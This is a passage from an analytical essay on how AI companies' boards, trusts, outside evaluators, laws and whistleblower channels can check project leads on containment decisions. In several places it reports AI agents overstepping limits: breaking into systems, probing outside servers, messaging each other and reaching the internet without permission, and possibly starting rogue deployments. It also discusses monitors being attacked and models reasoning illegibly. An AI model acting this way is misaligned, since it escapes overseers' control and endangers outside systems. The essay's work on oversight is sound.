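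OpenAI must also publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year, which implies a first deadline in late October 2026. Not For Private Gain found no report in September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The report would be a good place to disclose when the committee first heard about the events of May and June.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

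Anthropic has put a separate body above its board. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees and rules designed to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number of directors the trust elects was to grow over time, and it can now fill a majority of the seats.

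The trust can't give the project lead an order. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and has to act through the directors it elects. Trustees who wanted to stop a training run would first have to persuade those directors or replace them. That could work in a dispute that lasts months, but it is too slow to block a restart that the lead wants tonight.

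The trust also lacked a majority of the sitting directors in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed seven board seats, four of them for the trust to fill, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties, so if the trust's three directors had voted to overrule him and the other three had voted against, he would have cast the deciding vote on his own case. The trust could have secured its majority by filling the vacant seat.

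In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August risk report, and said that if he were the trust, he would at least request one next time. METR later reviewed parts of the report anyway, but the trust could have chosen a different subject, such as hacking. Mowshowitz thought it odd that the report left hacking out of its main threats, and Anthropic had discovered Claude's break-ins only weeks earlier. Requesting a review every time would also keep the requests from looking like accusations, as they will if the trust makes them only when something has visibly gone wrong.

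Technical competence is harder to find in Anthropic's oversight bodies than in OpenAI's. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience in an industry where regulators demand evidence before a launch, but neither man is an AI researcher. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), Mowshowitz describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust could compensate by hiring its own technical staff.

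The trust's independence depends on who can override it. An older post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or even abolish it. The LessWrong author loops found no such route in the company's charter, but the trust's governing agreement isn't public and may contain one. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus Anthropic filed for its stock market listing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees might well refuse to help the founders do that over a safety dispute, but they have a financial stake in the company, and a long pause would cost them money.

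### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its chief executive has a boss. Alphabet's directors can tell that boss, Alphabet's chief executive, to overrule the project lead without a crisis at the top of the company. OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors don't have this option. But Alphabet's directors also oversee Google's search, advertising and cloud businesses, so they can give AI containment only part of their attention. It is unclear whether any of them sits on the body that approves DeepMind's safety cases. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes.

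Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and board chair, and he holds most of the shareholder votes. Directors could outvote him at a board meeting, but he could replace them at the next election, so few if any could oppose him without risking their seats.

Elon Musk has similar control over xAI. Mowshowitz recalls him saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. If that is accurate, nobody at xAI has the specific job of reporting safety problems to the directors.

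### The case for founder control

Anthropic is moving some way towards the same model. Under its *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October, a company owned by the seven co-founders will receive a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including elections for the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The company will receive the share just before the listing is complete. In *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, Jin expected the listing in mid-November. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the arrangement with the two men's control of their own companies.

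The argument for founder control is that caution is expensive and investors may not tolerate it. If a listed company stopped its most advanced training run for six months, its share price might fall and large investors might vote out the directors who ordered the pause, or a rival might buy the weakened company and drop its safety rules. Founders with a permanent majority can prevent both. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, and that warning is more credible if investors can't punish the company for acting on it. Pressure from investors would be great at a company that The Standard expects to be worth $1.5 trillion.

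But the votes that protect a cautious founder also protect a reckless one. In a founder-controlled company, project leads may judge their own performance, and their incentives to rush don't disappear when investors lose their votes. Investors are a poor check on safety because many want speed, but they can at least remove a chief executive who has lied to them. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic's prospectus warns that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders. The founders' voting power also won't shrink if they sell their shares.

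Founder control is less concentrated at Anthropic than at Meta. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder still with the company has one vote on how to use the special share. If a simple majority decides, Dario Amodei needs three of the other six to agree with him, while Zuckerberg can act alone. Anthropic's founders will also elect only a minority of the board. Still, they have worked together for years, and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings. Daniela will also sit on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq usually requires such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

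Founder control is easiest to defend when somebody else can overrule the founders on safety. Anthropic has set up a body to do this, though nobody has seen it tested. There is no public sign that Meta or xAI has one.

### What the law expects of directors and officers

Shareholders can sue directors who fail to supervise a company. OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts set the standard. It comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims over illegal payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure they receive information about the company's compliance with the law. Under later rulings, directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any system for reporting compliance problems, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

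In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court made the duty more demanding for companies whose products can kill. Three people had died in 2015 after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had seen worrying test results, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Blue Bell argued that it was subject to food regulations and that its managers dealt with safety. The court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the directors themselves had to make an effort to monitor it.

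In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that directors relied on whatever managers chose to report. They also alleged that directors accepted management's assurance after the first crash that the aircraft was safe. The court allowed both kinds of claim to proceed, one that the board had no proper reporting system and the other that it ignored a warning.

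The McDonald's ruling of January 2023 extended the duty to officers, the senior executives who run a company day to day. Shareholders had accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that an officer must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them to their superiors.

A court would probably treat containment as mission critical for a company that builds models capable of breaking into well-protected systems. But OpenAI's directors would have a good defence to a claim that they had no reporting system, because their safety committee has delayed releases. The other possible claim, that the directors ignored warnings, would require shareholders to show that they knew about the warnings of May and June, and no public evidence shows that they did. A director who never heard about a warning is therefore safer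 in court than one who heard and hesitated. The McDonald's ruling partly corrects this problem by making it risky for an officer to keep a warning from the board. It may not cover the on-call staff who gave the advice of 27 June, because they were probably not officers.

These claims are very hard to win. The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so even serious carelessness isn't enough. They must also set out detailed facts before they can question anyone under oath. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. In March 2023, the court in the McDonald's case dismissed the claim against the directors because they had responded to the harassment. It also dismissed the claim against the officer, because the decision to sue him belonged to the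 board.

The duty also protects the company rather than the public. Only shareholders can bring such a claim, and any money they recover goes to the company. A hospital that lost its records to a runaway AI system would need another legal basis to sue. The memorandum with California is more useful in this respect, because the attorney general doesn't have to own shares and can take a dispute over it to a San Francisco court.

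A board could probably satisfy Delaware law with a committee, a regular agenda and slides from the project lead, but directors who want to be able to overrule the lead should require more thorough documentation.

### A quarterly safety report

The example below covers January to March at the imagined company. The head of internal review writes it and sends it to the lead and the directors at the same time, so the lead can answer it but can't edit it. A serious incident shouldn't wait for the end of the quarter, so the company requires that the safety committee hear about it within a day.

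Dissenting staff write their own entries, because a manager's summary of an objection tends to be milder than the objection. Every overdue action keeps its original deadline, so that an action the company has postponed four times doesn't appear to be on schedule.

| Item | Report of 2 April |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | The lead appeals against internal review's refusal to give 200 engineers access to the model from 14 April. |
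| Recommendation | Uphold the refusal until staff can explain the alert of 11 March. |
| Capability | The model solved 4 of 60 hacking tasks in February and 7 in March. The top threshold is 30. No test run crashed. |
| Serious incidents | One. On 11 March the model probed an outside server. The lead knew that day. The committee first hears of it in this report, 22 days later, which breaks the one-day rule. |
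| Stopped runs | 31. Staff restarted 28 after a second review, and 2 remain stopped. The lead restarted the run of 11 March without a second review. |
| Open exceptions | 5. The oldest is the connection to the package library, open for 49 days and renewed once. |
| Claims checked | Auditors traced 10 of the lead's 40 claims to the logs. The logs supported 9. The claim that "monitors cover all our work" was wrong, because nobody monitors the separate test runs. |
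| Dissenting view: on-call engineer | "I don't think this was a failed download. A retry would have used the same address, and these requests tried six." |
| Dissenting view: internal reviewer | "I would allow access for 20 engineers now. We learn little by waiting, and 20 people are easy to monitor." |
| Overdue actions | Block uploads through the package library. Owner: head of infrastructure. Original deadline: 28 February. Now 33 days late, after two postponements. |
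| What reviewers could not check | The first six hours of logs from the run of 11 March, which the system overwrote before anyone saved them. |
| The lead's reply, up to 100 words | "The engineers repeated the download and saw similar requests. I should have told the committee. Waiting will cost us about three weeks." |
| The directors' decision | To be completed by 9 April, with each director's vote and reasons. Until then, the 200 engineers have no access. |

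## Bringing in outside reviewers

The head of internal review depends on the company for a salary and perhaps a promotion. An outside reviewer has less to lose by contradicting the project's leader, but starts out knowing almost nothing about the project and learns only what the contract allows. A company can therefore get a gentle review without pressuring the reviewer or breaking the contract, if the contract limits the review to a narrow question and a short visit and lets the company approve the report.

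### What the contract has to settle

A narrow scope lets outside reviewers reach an answer quickly. Two people can find out in three weeks whether they can defeat a monitor, but nobody can establish in that time whether a whole company is safe. The danger is that whoever sets the scope also decides what reviewers will not examine. The scope of the Hugging Face investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards, so the investigators had no mandate to ask who approved the 7 July restart.

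A good scope covers training as well as the finished model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received launch candidates and early checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training. Testers can use these to learn how a model behaves, but not how staff responded when it misbehaved. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of scheming against their developers, argued in September 2026 that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier. It has proposed that outsiders assess whole training runs, which can include examining the training tasks, the rewards and the developer's response to warning signs. Reviewers would assess a project lead's judgement by examining that response.

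Companies have good reason to limit access, because an evaluator's employee might take secrets to a rival or somebody might hack the evaluator. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* attributes the first worry to AI companies generally. As for the second, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Precautions can address much of this risk. When METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to attack OpenAI's monitors in July and August, they used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and company staff stayed with them on site. But an engineer may speak less freely in front of an escort, so interviews need different rules from access to code.

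Those interviews matter because logs rarely explain why people made a decision. The server records from 27 June can show that agents were exchanging messages, but reviewers have to ask people who received the advice to let the run continue and what they thought of it. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help a reviewer find blind spots.

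A reviewer paid by the company it reviews can hire enough people but has a reason to keep that company happy. A reviewer funded by donors can keep operating if it loses the client, as long as the donors stay. METR relies on donors and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR still accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise cost it a great deal. Developers could instead pay into a shared fund and let someone else choose the reviewers, so that no reviewer's income depended on one company's goodwill.

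A company that can veto publication can suppress a bad result, but a reviewer with no limits could publish a working method for escaping a sandbox. The sensible compromise is to list, before anyone knows what the review will find, the kinds of information the company may remove, and to let the reviewer tell readers how much the removals matter. METR (2026) did something close to this in March, when it read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, proposes that every report also disclose who the auditors were, what they examined, which resources they had and how others reviewed their work.

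Light editing can also make it unclear who is responsible for a review. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this, but readers cannot tell which sentences, if any, Anthropic changed. It would be better for the company to publish its disagreements alongside the review.

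Contracts also need a clause for emergencies. Suppose a reviewer finds that agents are reading stored passwords. If the contract lets the reviewer speak only to a contact on the project, the lead may be the only senior person who finds out. The reviewer should be free to call the board's safety committee at the same time. Warning an outside victim is more delicate, because a false alarm could do damage and an accurate warning could reveal a security hole to other attackers. A reasonable rule would give the company 24 hours to warn the victim, after which the reviewer could do it.

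Finally, the company may end the arrangement. No contract can force people to be helpful, and a reviewer whose questions go unanswered has been shut out in practice, even if its pass is still valid. The contract can discourage withdrawal by requiring the company to announce it and letting the reviewer publish what it has found so far. Otherwise the reviewer will worry from the first day about losing access.

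### Reviewing what the company has written

In the least demanding arrangement, the reviewer looks for flaws in the argument of the developer's own risk report. For its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR (2025) received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

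This arrangement makes a company put its commitments in writing, so later changes of mind are visible, and it gave METR enough access to discover the miscounted survey answer. But the company chooses the subjects. If a report barely mentions a stopped training run, a reviewer working from the report may never learn of it. Such reviews are more useful for testing a general argument about risk than for finding an incident that the report's author left out.

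### METR's assessment of four companies

When an assessment covers several companies, no single company chooses what the evaluators examine. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, evaluators examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission.

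Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, the model's unedited written reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies decided which private facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. In it, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. This conclusion does not look alarmist, because that same month agents at OpenAI were exchanging messages and accessing the internet without permission.

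METR openly acknowledged what it had conceded to get the companies' cooperation. Any company could leave before approving the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Suppose five companies join such an exercise and one leaves after receiving an alarming private report. The public would then read about four companies with tolerable results, just as it would if only four had joined. A company's absence is therefore no evidence against it, and the results of those that stayed may look better than those of the industry as a whole.

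The treatment of redactions had a similar weakness. Companies could remove or anonymise any private information about themselves, and METR told readers about a removal only when it thought the removal was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details had been removed without notice. It could have given readers some idea of the extent of the redactions, without revealing any secrets, by publishing the number of removals from each company's material.

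METR also wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected the process. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes held back unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". This probably did little harm, since a careful writer would drop such claims about anyone. METR's effort to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies seems more harmful, because a director at the company with the weakest monitoring would badly want to know that it was the weakest.

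These concessions were defensible for a first attempt with four rival companies and no template. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It could then announce the participants at the start, but it would lose any company that joins only because it can leave without the public knowing.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access close to an employee's, and can follow a decision while people are still making it. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR. Dario Amodei had promised this first step in September, when he called on the industry to slow the pace of development.

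The team's six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, though it can insist on removing information in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on beforehand. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may describe those removals publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

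These terms came out of some bargaining. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's published terms provide for openness about redactions. They give less detail on how quickly METR may publish, which matters because a finding about a stopped run is much less useful after six months.

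METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture (their internal design). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval, but it fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. For the same reason, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

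The limit on seeing a model's architecture could occasionally matter a great deal. If a new design let a model reason in a form that people can't read, monitors that depend on reading its reasoning would stop working, and an evaluator who couldn't see the design might not understand why. Legal privilege is likely to cause more trouble. A company's lawyers often run the inquiry after a serious incident, and the evaluator may then be unable to see their interview notes and conclusions. The contract should state that the evaluator can still see logs, alerts and approvals, whatever the lawyers do with them.

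METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. An evaluator at the lowest level investigates a narrow subject and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at that level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and don't need approval, though Anthropic can redact their work on much the same terms as METR's.

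It is sensible to give a new evaluator less access until it has shown that it can keep secrets and do competent work. But Anthropic decides which evaluators get more, and it has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. SecureBio therefore has a reason to please Anthropic while it is judging Anthropic's work. Anthropic could remove this conflict of interest by publishing its standard for expanding an evaluator's access, or by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide.

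### Accenture and the problem of other business

Before the METR announcement, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies already run a joint business group, which they announced in December 2025.

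Around the same time, a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accountants learned this lesson when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work there. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit.

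Anthropic's own conditions make the choice of Accenture harder to defend, because they rule out evaluators that depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture earns about $70 billion a year and would survive the loss of one partner, but the careers of the people in the joint group depend on selling Anthropic's products. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company, but such a rule would not solve the problem at Accenture, where the firm itself has the interest.

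But Accenture can supply far more people than any nonprofit. A company might reasonably hire it to build and run tests, and let someone without a sales relationship judge the results.

Gyges thinks that METR isn't independent enough either, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accounting firm would take a person off an audit over some relationships of this kind, and METR could adopt a similar rule and publish how often it applies it. METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning and survey methods in its published work, which is some evidence that it doesn't go easy on its friends. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement, a problem that no conflict-of-interest policy can solve.

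### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman responded to Amodei in September by promising that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire provide less access than that, and they differ considerably.

Apollo has the fullest published terms. Six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI and write two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. They may speak with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under a further condition quoted by thezvi, Apollo can publish what it learns in staff discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm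 something.

A company has some reason to want this condition, because gossip can be wrong. The rule about unapproved staff is harder to justify. At the imagined company, the on-call engineer who doubted the failed download would be the most useful person for a reviewer to meet, and probably wouldn't be on the lead's list. Under Apollo's terms, the engineer could not discuss that doubt in any depth without the employer finding out. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly retreating from it.

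METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

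Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap matters most for holding a lead to account, because all four technical studies could be done well without anyone asking who approved a restart or whether that person had read the logs.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams. The magazine discloses that its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism.

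After the exercise in July and August, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not disclose that it had done so. OpenAI has since loosened its terms, and Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

| Reviewer and company | People and time | Contact with staff | Limits on publication |
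|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | Some technical staff | A broad summary only; reviewers could not disclose redactions |
| METR's assessment of four companies | A one-month assessment window | Company staff worked with METR on the process | No veto; METR noted only the redactions it thought highly relevant |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Staff may speak as they would to a colleague | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public |
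| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Not public | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Staff OpenAI has approved in advance | OpenAI may request redactions; Apollo may explain their effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Researchers OpenAI has approved in advance | Nothing on models used only internally |

### The comparison with bank examiners

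Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks because a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can. The company concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs was more critical in Global Security Mag, saying that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks have teams of rotating examiners with decades of established procedure behind them. Six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

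The numbers are slightly less lopsided than they sound. In 2012 the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, told the Senate that the agency had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. The bank then employed about 260,000 people, or roughly 4,000 for each examiner. Anthropic employs thousands, so each of METR's six has perhaps a quarter as many people to watch. But most of a bank's staff do routine work in branches, and the examiners can call on the rest of their agency, while METR has only about 35 employees in all, by Gyges' account.

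Six reviewers who read a random sample of containment decisions can find a pattern of bad decisions but will probably miss a single disastrous one. If they read 40 of a quarter's 400 decisions, they have a 10 per cent chance of reading the disastrous one. The auditor who checks a sample of the lead's claims against the logs has the same limitation.

Reviewers can do better than picking files at random. The imagined company stopped 31 runs between January and March, few enough for six people to read every file, including the one on the restart that broke the rule.

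AI tools can also help a small team do more, though less reliably. During the Hugging Face investigation, the people from METR and Redwood had six days on site in total and handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Bank examiners and outside AI evaluators differ more in legal power than in number. American bank examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it and remove its managers. Banks pay fees for their supervision but can't choose or dismiss the examiners, and a senior examiner must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and none of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a run.

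Evaluators such as METR have one advantage over bank examiners, which is that they can tell everyone what they find at once, including the directors, investors and staff. American law keeps bank examination reports secret, so the public usually learns what examiners knew only after a bank has failed.

Having many reviewers with strong powers doesn't guarantee that problems are prevented or fixed. Examiners inside JPMorgan did not prevent trades in its London office that lost more than $6 billion in 2012. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. A Federal Reserve review found that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. An AI evaluator can make the same mistake by politely raising a concern again and again, so each finding should have a deadline. If it is still unresolved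 by then, it should go to the safety committee and then to the public.

### What the law adds

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over which risks outsiders examine and what those outsiders may see. It has still had some effect. ITPro quotes OpenAI's statement that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. But a company can meet such a commitment with a six-week study that it chooses itself.

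Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Unlike METR, it does not need a developer's invitation to review a model. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

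American legislators have concentrated on audits. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and the federal FRONTIER Act is a proposal. Annual audits would at least continue whatever the previous one found, but they are a slow way to examine a single decision. If auditors reviewed each calendar year after it ended, they would examine a March decision to restart a model about ten months later at the earliest. By then the model might be in service and the engineers on other projects, so an audit law helps most if it also requires companies to preserve the logs and approvals.

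Two Californian bills from 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would have given developers a strong reason to accept review, but an equally strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill became law that year.

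The European Commission's powers also have a gap at the stage where most containment decisions happen. The AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and it is unclear how far the Commission's powers cover the training of a model that no customer has used yet. If the imagined company restarted its training run in March and put the model on sale in July, the Commission might have no clear right before July to ask why it restarted.

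## Protecting staff who contradict the lead

At the imagined company, the on-call engineer could have explained in March why the restart was a mistake. The engineer had read the logs and seen requests to six different addresses, which a retried download wouldn't produce. Staff are often the first to know that a lead's account is wrong, because they handle the evidence before anyone summarises it. They know which test somebody cut short and what the first draft of a slide said.

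Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could ship on time. The employees said no extra security followed. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

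The employees who wrote the emails had identified the right weakness, since OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests from which the agents attacked. The emails don't show that any executive knew in June about the agents' message board, but they reached people with the power to act. Those people wanted to ship on time, and there is no sign that anyone without that incentive had to read the emails.

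Staff can be wrong too. OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that the run did not need to be stopped, and most employees see only their own part of a project. A reporting channel should therefore bring a concern to somebody who can check it, without assuming that it is correct.

### A channel that bypasses the lead

The engineer starts by writing the concern down, separating what they saw from what they think it means and saying where the evidence is. "The model tried six addresses on 11 March, and the logs are in this folder" gives the recipient something to check, whereas "I'm worried about the March run" can be answered with reassurance alone.

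The note goes to a named person outside the lead's reporting line, such as the head of internal review. The company should name a substitute in case the concern is about that person. A general safety inbox is a poor recipient because no particular person is responsible if the note goes unread.

The recipient then has a deadline, perhaps one working day if the system is still running and ten if it isn't. The reply must describe what the recipient checked, since "we have looked into this" doesn't show how much work was done. If the deadline passes, or the engineer thinks the answer is wrong, the note goes to the chair of the board's safety committee, and the engineer shouldn't need anyone's permission to send it.

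The engineer must also be free to go to a government authority without finishing the internal steps first. A company would like to hear about a problem before the attorney general does, and it can encourage this by answering staff quickly. But a rule requiring staff to wait would let a dishonest lead hide evidence before the authority found out.

Finally, the company stores the note, the reply and the evidence where project staff can't alter them, and gives the engineer a dated receipt. If the engineer resigns or is dismissed, the concern stays open and the recipient must still give the committee an answer. The committee should also have to approve the dismissal of anyone with an open concern. The company could still dismiss such people, but it would first have to show its evidence to someone the concern doesn't embarrass.

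Anonymity protects staff less than it seems to. If only four people read the logs on a given night, the lead can guess who wrote an anonymous note about the logs, so the engineer who wrote it needs protection that still works after the lead has guessed.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were safety researchers at OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on its safety team. Both men worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR. OpenAI dismissed all three around the end of September 2026.

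Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of what happened before the researchers lost their jobs. Over the summer, Balesni had argued that AI companies should agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't read, because readable reasoning helps reveal misbehaviour. He discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI also authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Korbak had complained internally that METR would get too little access for its investigation.

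On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

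The three say they received different explanations. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had received access to the mailbox for recruiting work. She says she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

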